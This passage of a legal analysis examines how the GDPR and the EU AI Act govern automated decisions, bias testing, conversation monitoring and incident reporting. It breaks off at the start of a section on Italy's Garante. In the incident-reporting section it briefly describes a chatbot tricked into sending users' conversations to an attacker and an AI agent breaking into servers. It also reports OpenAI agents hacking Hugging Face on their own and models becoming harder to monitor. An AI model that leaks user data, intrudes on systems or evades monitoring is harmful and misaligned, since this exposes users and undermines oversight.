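Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The European data protection authorities read this as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines, and the Court of Justice has since done the same, so people do not have to invoke the right.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The GDPR's recitals mention the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Most chatbot answers fall outside Article 22 because they involve no decision about a person.

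A business cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every result without reading it. Under the 2017 guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data.

The largest fine so far under these rules did not involve a language model. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) reports that Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with poor customer reviews, and permanently removed those whose reviews stayed poor. The drivers lost their income from Uber in the meantime. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

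Article 22 allows a fully automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the business relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The business may base the decision on special category data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

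### When a score is already a decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

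The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the scoring logic to the loan applicant, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

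Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the lender uses it. The Court relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score that a lender treats as one factor among several might not be a decision. But where the lender relies heavily on the score, a bank employee's signature on the letter doesn't exempt the agency from Article 22.

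The agency then needs its own exception. SCHUFA had no contract with the woman and no explicit consent from her, so it had to rely on German law, but the referring court doubted that the relevant provision was compatible with the GDPR. Any other company that scores strangers for its customers would have the same difficulty.

### What a business has to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

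The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form that she can understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result could be. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right of access. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access in such cases. An Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

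This standard is harder to meet with a language model than with a credit score. A conventional scoring formula has a fixed list of factors, so the company can name the ones that counted most, but a language model that reads a CV has no such list. If prompted, the model will generate an explanation, but it may not match the computation that produced the score, so the company cannot rely on it to describe to the applicant the procedure actually applied.

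A business can still explain a decision by following the Court's suggestion about different data. It can change one detail in the application, such as adding two years of experience, run it again several times and report how the score changes. To do this months later, it must have kept the prompt and settings and still have access to the same version of the model. Old versions soon become unavailable, so a business that wants to explain its decisions should run these tests early.

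### Does SCHUFA reach the company that built the model?

The argument for applying SCHUFA to the developer is that general-purpose models can leave the same gap in protection that the Court wanted to close. A business may rely on a model's output as heavily as a bank relies on a credit score, without knowing how the model reached it. The developer knows more about this, but can argue that it made no decision.

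The developer's position still differs from SCHUFA's. SCHUFA held data about the woman, chose the factors and calculated a value specifically to predict whether she would repay. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that a customer will use it to assess anyone. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it is normally only a processor of the applicants' data. Article 22 requires the controller to provide the safeguards, and a processor could hardly let people contest its customer's decision.

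SCHUFA is therefore better read as covering whoever chooses to evaluate people and sets the method. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* describes the ruling as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. That description fits a recruitment software firm that rates applicants by its own criteria for many employers, but not the company whose model the firm rents.

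A developer can still be directly responsible, for example when it sells a finished recruitment product with its own scoring method, or when its software closes a user's account for suspected misuse. Someone who needs the account for work could argue that losing it affects them significantly, much as Uber's drivers did.

When the rules apply, a business must explain the decision, but the GDPR gives it no direct right to learn from the developer how the model works. The business has to negotiate for that information in its contract or choose a simpler tool.

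### An employer with 400 applicants

Suppose Anna and 399 other people apply for a job as an accountant. The employer uses a tool that a software firm built on a general-purpose model. The tool scores each application and shows the recruiter the top 20. It ranks Anna 61st, and she receives an automatic rejection.

Article 22 applies to Anna's rejection because nobody read her application. The recruiter read the application ranked 15th, so rejecting that applicant falls outside Article 22 if the recruiter formed an independent view. If the recruiter almost always follows the ranking, the score itself may count as the decision under SCHUFA.

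The employer will struggle to find an exception for Anna's rejection. The 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist before it can enter into a contract, but a recruiter can read 400 applications in a few days. Consent is also a weak basis, since applicants may fear that refusing will lose them the job. If the tool marked Anna down because it found her forum post about heart surgery, the decision would be based on health data, and the employer would need her explicit consent or a specific law.

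The duties fall on the three companies as follows:

| Company | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Usually none | Give the software firm the information it needs, under a written agreement (Article 25) |
| Software firm | Assist the employer; full duties if it scores applicants by its own method | Design the tool for human oversight (Article 14) and supply instructions |
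| Employer | Find an exception, offer human review, explain the logic | Appoint competent overseers and inform applicants (Article 26); explain the tool's role in the decision (Article 86) |

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee the tool must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. Article 26 requires the employer to give them training, support and authority. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool on them, and tell existing staff and their representatives before it uses such a system at work.

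The oversight rules in Article 14 of the AI Act do not require a person to decide each case. An employer could have a trained supervisor check samples of the tool's results each week and still let the tool reject 380 people automatically. That might satisfy Article 14, but it would breach Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception applied.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR leaves out, because it applies when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person was involved. Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the employer must give the explanation, while the tool's provider only supplies the information needed to write it. The applicant in 15th place could therefore learn what part the score played. Article 86 does not give that applicant a right to human review or to contest the result. If an employer adds real human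 review to its process, applicants therefore lose the right to challenge the outcome under Article 22 of the GDPR, though they would still have anti-discrimination law.

In November 2026, the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment, including AI screening of candidates, as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027, in which national authorities take part voluntarily. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, an article from a supplier of privacy software, advises employers to measure how often recruiters depart from the tool's recommendation and whether they have the time and data to do so. This is sensible, although a low rate proves little by itself, because recruiters may agree with a good ranking. The article also notes that a tool can determine the outcome by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's usual view.

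### Uses and dates that the AI Act leaves out

The two laws cover different decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in every field, but only to fully automated decisions. Articles 14, 26 and 86 of the AI Act also apply when a person takes part in the decision. However, Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and the same limit applies to Articles 14 and 26 for stand-alone tools. The list includes recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring and admission to education, but not choosing tenants or handling home insurance claims. If a landlord asks a chatbot to rank applicants and then makes a considered choice, neither law entitles the applicants to an explanation of the ranking.

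An employer might instead skip the specialised tool and paste the 400 applications into an ordinary chatbot. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the employer would then become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It would have design and documentation duties that it cannot meet. The chatbot company must help by providing information, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses, which it can easily do in its terms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, has made breaches of these cooperation duties subject to fines.

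Articles 14 and 26 start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, like the other high-risk duties. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a chapter that the AI Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start in December 2027, so a court would probably conclude that nobody can use Article 86 before then. The Commission's guidance on the classification was also still a draft in August, according to Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft.

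Some applicants will wait much longer, because the AI Act will not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline. A software firm could release its recruitment tool in November 2027 and leave it unchanged. That would be difficult for a tool built on a general-purpose model, since the model's developer will eventually retire it, and replacing it could well count as a significant change.

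Until then, the GDPR and national law have to protect people like Anna. Spain has moved ahead of the AI Act's timetable. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Royal Decree 723/2026 gives employers 30 working days to answer requests from existing workers.

### Agents and recommendations

An AI agent uses other software to carry out tasks for a user, such as sending emails, filling in forms or buying things. If Anna's agent cancels her phone contract, the result has a legal effect on her, but she asked for it. The company that runs the agent could rely on its contract with her or on her explicit consent. It would then have to give her a way to reach a person and challenge what the agent did. (Whether the company may train models on what the agent reads along the way is a separate question.)

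Harder questions arise when an agent affects other people. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to choose a tenant from thirty applicants and reject the rest. The landlord decided why the data are used and is therefore the controller, and Article 22 applies because no person assessed the applicants. If the agent also chose the criteria and searched the web for each applicant's name, the company behind it looks more like SCHUFA. The GDPR treats a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing as a controller, regardless of its contract. The landlord's vague instruction would leave many of those choices to the agent, but a court might still attribute them to the landlord, who could have been more precise.

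Recommendations may also count as decisions. The EDPB does not rule out that showing users specific content through a recommender system could be a decision under Article 22, notably when the consequences for them can be serious. It takes this position in the final version, dated 17 September 2026, of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, which concern the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries.

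Respondents to the consultation criticised applying Article 22 to recommender systems, advertising and the automated removal of illegal content. The EDPB kept its view and responded in a footnote to criticism of its broad reading. However, it accepted that the DSA can authorise automated content moderation, which gives platforms an exception to Article 22 for that activity.

The guidelines deal with platforms, but their reasoning could extend to a chatbot that suggests lenders or doctors. This would usually change little, because the user reads the suggestions and chooses. The case for applying the rules is stronger when a job site uses a model to decide who sees a job advertisement, because people who never see it cannot apply and have no rejection to contest.

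### The proposal to relax Article 22

The Commission's Data Omnibus would rewrite the opening of Article 22. The current text gives people a right and then lists three exceptions. The new text would allow businesses to take fully automated decisions, but only in those three situations. Rijo describes this as an attempt to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The rewording alone would change little, since decisions outside the three situations would remain unlawful.

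A change to the contract exception matters more. Under it, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The comparison with a human decision is the main limit on what counts as "necessary". Without it, Anna's employer could reject 380 people automatically by showing that it needed to choose someone. Anna could still demand human review afterwards, but only if she knew that software had rejected her. Supporters of the change can argue that the present exception is nearly useless, because a person could take almost any decision, given enough time.

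Britain has already gone further. Since February 2026, the UK GDPR has generally allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, while keeping stricter rules for special category data.

The Commission's change is not law, because Parliament has not yet taken a position on the Data Omnibus. For now, the employer must justify why a recruiter could not have read the 400 applications.

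## Do the AI Act's duties on documentation, testing and monitoring help or hinder GDPR compliance?

Most of the paperwork the AI Act requires either helps a company comply with the GDPR or repeats work it already has to do. The two laws conflict where the AI Act gives a company a reason to collect or keep more personal data. Testing a system for bias may require data on people's health or ethnicity, and monitoring for misuse means checking what users write. EU legislators resolved most of the conflict over bias testing in 2026, but not the one over monitoring.

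| AI Act duty | GDPR counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training data | Notices to the people concerned | Support, but no substitute |
| Technical documentation | Records that prove compliance | Support |
| Systemic risk and fundamental rights assessments | Data protection impact assessment | Repetition, which companies can reduce |
| Bias testing | Ban on processing sensitive data | Conflict, mostly resolved by an exception |
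| Misuse monitoring and logs | Data minimisation and storage limitation | Conflict, mostly unresolved |
| Serious incident reports | 72-hour breach notice | Repetition, with different triggers |

### The training summary and the privacy notice

Providers write the public summary of training data on a template that the Commission published in July 2025. It has three parts:

- General information covers the model's name and release date, the kinds of data (such as text or images), their approximate size and the date when collection ended.
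- The list of sources covers public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, scraped websites, data from the provider's own users, and synthetic data.
- The last part describes how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The provider names its crawlers and lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A few large websites probably supply most of the text, so the list gives a good picture of the dataset as a whole, but it could easily leave out small websites like the cycling forum where Anna wrote about her heart surgery.

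The GDPR notice has different contents. Under Article 14, a developer that scraped Anna's post must tell her who it is, why and on what legal basis it uses her data, what kinds of data it has, how long it will keep them, where it got them, and how she can object or complain. It must normally do this within a month, though the EDPB lets it publish the information instead if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort.

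Only the source of the data appears in both the AI Act's summary and the GDPR's notice. The summary is more precise about it, because the GDPR's Recital 61 lets a company with many sources describe them in general terms. Anna can use the summary to find out where a developer collected its data and the notice to find out what she can do about it. A developer could help her with little effort by putting both on one page, but neither law requires this.

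The section on user data may be the most useful part of the summary for regulators. In it, a provider must state whether it trained the model on users' interactions with its services. If the provider says it did, but its privacy policy never mentioned training, the data protection authority has evidence of a breach before it opens an investigation.

The AI Act's public summary of training content cannot replace the GDPR's privacy notice, partly because the summary appears only when the model is released, long after the scraping. The EDPB made a similar point about online advertising in its guidelines on the Digital Services Act. Platforms explain an advertisement to users when they show it, possibly after they have processed the users' data, whereas the GDPR requires them to inform users when they collect the data.

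Roccia's *A view from Brussels* quotes Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, as saying that transparency under the AI Act can help a company meet some of the GDPR's accountability requirements. Stephan Geering, who is responsible for compliance at the education software company Blackboard, added that transparency under the GDPR informs people so that they can use their rights, while transparency about AI can help build trust in the technology.

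### Technical documentation as evidence

A company must be able to prove that it complies with the GDPR, and Article 30 requires it to keep a record of its processing. The record states the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients and, where possible, the retention periods and security measures. A developer could describe the training of a large language model in this format on a single page.

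The technical documentation under Annex XI of the AI Act covers the training data in much more detail. The provider has to explain how it obtained and cleaned the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable bias. A data protection authority needs these facts to check whether a developer removed phone numbers before training, or whether its claim that a model is anonymous is plausible. A developer that has to record these facts for the AI Office will also find it harder to tell another regulator that it does not know where its data came from.

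A data protection authority that has no role under the AI Act cannot request this documentation under Article 53, but Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand any information it needs for its tasks. When the European Parliament and Council changed the rules on cooperation between authorities in 2026, they confirmed in a recital that bodies protecting fundamental rights keep any power they have to request information directly from companies.

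The technical documentation leaves out the judgments in the GDPR analysis, such as why the company's interest outweighs the interests of the people in the data. A developer therefore still has to write its own assessment of legitimate interest, but it can take the facts from the technical documentation, and the two must agree. Good records seem to be difficult to write in practice, since the Irish Data Protection Commission's September 2026 report on AI supervision has a separate chapter on documentation and its common pitfalls.

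### Three impact assessments

A developer must complete its data protection impact assessment before it starts processing, which for a general-purpose model means before it scrapes the web. Providers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks under Article 55 of the AI Act. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice always assess four of these risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Privacy is not one of the four, though signatories must also consider other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights. A company could still report thoroughly on bioweapons and cyberattacks while writing very little about the people in its training data.

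The two assessments overlap where a model's abilities threaten privacy. A model that can work out who wrote an anonymous post is a risk to the writer under the GDPR, and possibly a systemic risk if millions of people use it. The EDPB says that when very large online platforms identify systemic risks, a data protection impact assessment is likely to be mandatory, and that collecting less data may help reduce those risks. Both points apply equally to models.

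Some organisations that use high-risk systems must write the third document, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act requires it from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could affect and harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

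Many private businesses that use high-risk systems do not need one:

| Organisation | Data protection assessment | Fundamental rights assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Private employer that ranks 400 applicants | Yes | No |
| Town council that uses the same tool | Yes | Yes |
| Bank that scores loan applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Landlord who ranks tenants with a chatbot | Possibly | No |

According to Roccia, Pažereckaitė made the same point more generally. She said that an organisation that needs a fundamental rights assessment will most likely need a data protection assessment too, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. She also said that the data protection assessment is broader, while the fundamental rights assessment concerns specific cases.

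A town council would have to describe its recruitment tool, the applicants and the safeguards in both its data protection assessment and its fundamental rights assessment. The European Parliament and Council reduced this repetition in the AI Omnibus. The town council may now refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment. The original text said only that the fundamental rights assessment should complement the data protection assessment. Article 26 of the AI Act also helps, because it requires organisations to use the instructions from a high-risk system's provider when they write their data protection assessment. Until now, many of them have had to assess software without knowing much about it.

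The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and organisations must use the final version when the duty to carry out these assessments starts on 2 December 2027. They must also send the results of every assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. Data protection authorities see few of the impact assessments made under the GDPR, because they receive one only if they ask for it or if the organisation consults them about a high remaining risk.

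The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, already combines the GDPR's data protection impact assessment with the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. The organisation describes the project and the AI system once, then checks whether it needs each assessment. One section covers whether it may lawfully use data to train AI. The template is 64 pages long, so completing it will still be a lot of work for a small town council.

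If an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the company must also carry out a risk assessment under the DSA. According to a recital in the AI Omnibus, this assessment is the first point of entry for examining the system, though the AI Office can still investigate it later.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Testing whether a recruitment tool marks down disabled applicants requires knowing which applicants are disabled. The GDPR forbids processing this information unless an exception applies. Inferring disability from other data does not avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information are also sensitive.

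The AI Act has contained an exception for bias testing from the beginning, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission proposed a much wider one in November 2025, and legislators adopted a narrower version as Article 4a:

| | Original Article 10(5) | Commission's proposal | Article 4a as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
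| Standard | Strictly necessary | Necessary for high-risk providers; necessary and proportionate for others | Strictly necessary for everyone |
| Duty to test | Yes, for these providers | Unclear for others | Expressly none for others |

The data protection regulators influenced the result. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, they supported extending the exception in principle, because a biased system can harm more people than the testing does and no list of high-risk uses will contain every system that can cause serious harm. But they wanted to restore the standard of strict necessity, and to limit the exception for other systems and models to cases where the risk from bias is serious enough to justify using sensitive data. They also asked for examples of such systems, and objected that the word "may" left it unclear whether companies had a duty to test.

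The European Parliament and Council restored the strict necessity requirement and settled the question about the duty. They limited the wider exception to biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Their only example is software that assesses applications for public permits or licences. They did not separately require the bias to be serious, so a company can probably argue that almost any bias against a protected group harms fundamental rights. The main limit is therefore that the company must strictly need the data.

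Suppose the software firm behind the recruitment tool wants to know whether the tool disadvantages people with Turkish names. It can send the tool the same CV twice, once from Mia Müller and once from Elif Yılmaz, and compare the scores. This test needs no real applicants. The exception would therefore not apply, because Article 4a requires a company to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.

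Invented CVs are less useful for detecting bias against disabled applicants. These applicants may have gaps in their careers, unusual working hours or qualifications from special schools, and the firm may not know which of these details the tool penalises. Real data could show this, but under Article 4a a firm that uses them must pseudonymise them, limit their reuse, control and document who sees them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also explain in its GDPR record of processing why it strictly needed the data. No other party may receive or access them.

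That last condition is a practical problem because the employer has the applicants' data, but the software firm knows how the tool works. Under the original exception, the employer could not use sensitive data to test the tool, because it was not the provider. Now it can, but it may have too few applicants to detect bias. If 20 of 400 applicants are disabled and the tool selects 20 people, an unbiased tool would select one disabled applicant on average, and none about a third of the time. An employer that sees none on the list therefore cannot tell whether the tool is biased or the result is chance. The firm could get a clear answer by combining data from a hundred employers, but they are not allowed to share it.

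The AI Act does not define "other parties". The GDPR does not treat a processor, such as an auditor who works on the employer's instructions, as a third party, and it would make sense to read the AI Act the same way. Otherwise, few small employers could use the exception, because most have no one on staff who can run the tests.

The exception lifts the ban on processing sensitive data, but a company also needs one of the ordinary legal bases. A provider of a high-risk system can rely on its legal duty to look for bias. A developer that checks whether its general-purpose model gives worse medical advice to some ethnic groups has no such duty, so it would normally rely on legitimate interest. It may use the exception only to detect and correct bias, so the exception does not affect the separate dispute over sensitive data in ordinary training sets.

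Disagreement remains over supervision and balance. The EDPB and EDPS insisted that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising this use of data. Geering said that "the balance isn't quite right yet", even though the AI Omnibus had widened the exception. The strict necessity standard makes testing slower and riskier for companies, but a looser standard is hard to justify while companies have barely tried to use the exception.

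### Monitoring conversations

The AI Act doesn't require chatbot companies to read their users' conversations, but several of its duties give them reasons to. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to mitigate risks such as cyberattacks, which is difficult if it doesn't know how people use the model. It also has to keep track of serious incidents. The Code of Practice suggests methods such as user reports, rewards for finding faults, and privacy-preserving logs.

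The new ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images is another reason to monitor use, because image generators need reasonable safeguards to stay outside it. A recital of the AI Omnibus lists filters, content classification and abuse detection as examples. For companies that offer their systems through a website or platform, it also lists following up on and reporting misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". Legislators thus expected some monitoring, within limits set by the GDPR.

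A company may want to store a lot of data to detect misuse. Someone planning an attack can split the work into fifty harmless-looking questions and ask them from several accounts. A filter that checks each message without storing it would miss the pattern, while a company that keeps months of conversations might see it. The GDPR weighs against keeping them, because almost all of the conversations come from people like Anna, who asked about her recovery.

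The company can design its monitoring to limit this conflict. It can check messages automatically as they arrive, keep only the flagged ones, hide users' names from the employees who review them, and delete the rest after a short period. To detect patterns, it could keep a label such as "asked about malware" and delete the text. It would still store some information about innocent users, but far less than if it kept every message.

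### Does the AI Act create a "legal obligation" to process data?

Under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, a company may process personal data when this is necessary to meet an obligation under EU or national law. Users can object to processing based on legitimate interest but not to processing based on a legal obligation. A company can also refuse a request for erasure if a legal obligation requires it to process the data.

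The EDPB's treatment of the DSA is the best guide to how regulators might apply this to the AI Act. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms to protect minors but does not say which data they must process to do so. The EDPB accepted that the article can serve as a legal basis if the platform shows that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It added that platforms should avoid age checks that allow unambiguous identification of users, and should not permanently store a user's age or age range on this basis alone. It also named legitimate interest as a possible basis for platforms' voluntary investigations into illegal content. Respondents welcomed this, according to the EDPB's summary of the consultation.

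Applied to the AI Act, this approach would give the following results:

| Processing | Rule behind it | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a high-risk system's logs for six months | Articles 19 and 26 | Legal obligation |
| Keeping data that the AI Office has ordered a company to retain | Article 75a | Legal obligation |
| Reporting a serious incident | Article 55 or 73 | Legal obligation |
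| Checking conversations for help with weapons, on a model with systemic risk | Article 55, in general terms | Legal obligation is arguable; otherwise legitimate interest |
| Checking conversations on a smaller model for breaches of the terms of use | None | Legitimate interest |

The fourth row is the difficult one. A company could argue that its duty to mitigate systemic risk is no vaguer than a platform's duty to protect minors. But Article 55 gives providers a choice of methods, so the company would have to explain why less data would not be enough. It also cannot rely on the Code of Practice alone, because signing is voluntary. Under Recital 63 of the AI Act, the Act is not normally a ground for processing personal data. This does not seem to rule out the argument, since the ground would come from the GDPR, but no court has decided the point.

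Even a company that wins this argument needs an exception for sensitive data. A filter that scans Anna's message about her heart processes health data, and the exception in Article 4a covers only bias. The company could ask for explicit consent, but monitoring that users can refuse would miss the people it is meant to catch. Like developers defending their use of training data, it might compare itself to a search engine that comes across sensitive data incidentally, but the comparison is weaker here because the company stores the conversations itself. The AI Omnibus did not add an exception for safety monitoring, but legislators could create a narrow one with conditions like those in Article 4a.

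Logs of high-risk systems raise fewer problems. A recruitment tool's log could record when the tool scored Anna, the model version, the score and whether a recruiter changed the result. It need not contain her whole application. The log would also help Anna if she were rejected, because an employer that has to explain the rejection months later needs this information.

The European Parliament and Council have given the AI Office a new power to order companies to keep data. It applies to AI systems that a company or group builds on its own general-purpose model, and to those that form part of a very large platform or search engine. An order can cover all data and documents that the office considers necessary for checking compliance, so a chatbot company could have to keep conversations that it would otherwise delete.

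In 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs as evidence in a copyright case. That order does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, which recognises only obligations under EU or member state law. An order from the AI Office would count, but it would have to be proportionate. An order covering every European user's conversations would be hard to justify if a sample were enough.

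### One leak, two reports

Suppose a company with its European headquarters in Dublin runs a chatbot on its own model, which has systemic risk. The company has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. At nine on a Monday morning, its engineers discover that an attacker has tricked the chatbot into sending 20,000 users' conversations, including Anna's about her heart, to an outside server.

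The GDPR's deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the breach:

1. By nine on Thursday, 72 hours later, it must notify the Irish authority. It has to describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and its countermeasures. It can add missing details later.
2. It must tell Anna and the other users without undue delay, because the leak of such conversations is likely to put them at high risk.
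3. It must document the breach so that the authority can check how it responded.

If the company had no establishment in the EU, it would have to notify the authority in every member state where affected users live. If the leaked conversations came from a bank's customer service, the company would be the bank's processor and would have to tell the bank without undue delay. The bank would then have to notify the authority.

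The company must also report the leak to the AI Office if it is a "serious incident". The AI Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The GDPR is such a law, so the leak could fall into the last category.

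A leak does not automatically mean that a company infringed the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, that a leak alone does not prove that an organisation's security was inadequate. A company that reports a leak to the AI Office as an infringement of fundamental rights law comes close to admitting that it broke the GDPR. Its lawyers may well advise it to describe the incident as a cyberattack, or not to report it if they think its security was adequate.

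The cause of a leak also affects whether it counts as a malfunction of the AI system. This is debatable if a fault in the website's ordinary software shows users each other's conversations, but there is little doubt if the model repeats conversations it memorised in training. The GDPR requires a notification in either case unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

If the company does report, the Code of Practice sets the timetable. The first report is due within five days (by Saturday) for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and within 15 days (by the Tuesday two weeks later) for an infringement of fundamental rights law. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The authority in Dublin will therefore usually hear first, and the company can reuse much of that text in the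 second report, which needs more on the model's role and less on the people affected.

From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Under the AI Omnibus, companies whose systems the AI Office supervises will report to the office, which must promptly inform the national authority.

Some incidents must be reported only under the AI Act. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers and damages them may cause a serious incident without revealing personal data. If it does copy personal data, the company that owns the servers has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, while the agent's provider reports to the AI Office.

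*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen referred in November to a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents acting on their own. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where the EU was affected, and how they have changed their risk assessment and security since. It has also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If these reports are true, companies will have a stronger reason to record what their agents do, which will increase the conflict with the GDPR's data minimisation principle.

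The Commission's Data Omnibus would ease the GDPR's rules on reporting breaches. Companies would have 96 hours to report instead of 72, notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and use a single EU portal for reports under several laws. As proposed, the portal would not cover the AI Act, so the company in Dublin would still report the leak twice.

### The joint guidelines

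In December 2024 the EDPB called for clarity on how the GDPR fits together with other digital laws, particularly the AI Act. It is now writing guidelines on the two laws with the Commission. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia for a 2026 conference, lists the topics as transparency, risk assessment, accountability, responsibility along the supply chain, bias detection and decisions made with AI. Pažereckaitė said the guidelines would be general but practical, with concrete examples. They could confirm that an organisation may cover both laws' impact assessments in one document.

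The expected date of the joint guidelines on the interplay between the GDPR and the AI Act has slipped repeatedly. In late 2025, Andrews reported in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected them by early 2026. In January 2026, the Joint Opinion scheduled them for later that year. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that a draft would go to public consultation in the coming months, whatever happened to the two omnibus proposals. In June, Roccia wrote that a draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year.

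Neither the Commission nor the EDPB appears to have published a draft by early December 2026, so a final version will not be ready this year. The EDPB's guidelines on the DSA took just over a year to go from draft to final version, with 33 consultation responses, and a text that two institutions must agree on is unlikely to be faster.

Companies can manage without the guidelines on most of the listed topics, because the AI Omnibus has already settled the standard for bias testing and allowed cross-references between impact assessments. They have more need of guidance on monitoring conversations and on incident reports, which are not on the list.

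## What did Italy's data protection authority do about chatbots, and what survived in court?

Since 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against the companies behind four chatbots: ChatGPT, Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI. Its emergency orders took effect quickly, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks. In March 2026, a judge in Rome annulled the Garante's largest chatbot fine, €15 million against OpenAI, because Ireland's authority had become responsible for OpenAI before the Garante decided the case. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

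### From a software bug to an emergency ban

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. For about nine hours, it also exposed personal details of some ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. The bug affected 1.2% of the subscribers active at the time, and up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day and wrote to the users on 24 March.

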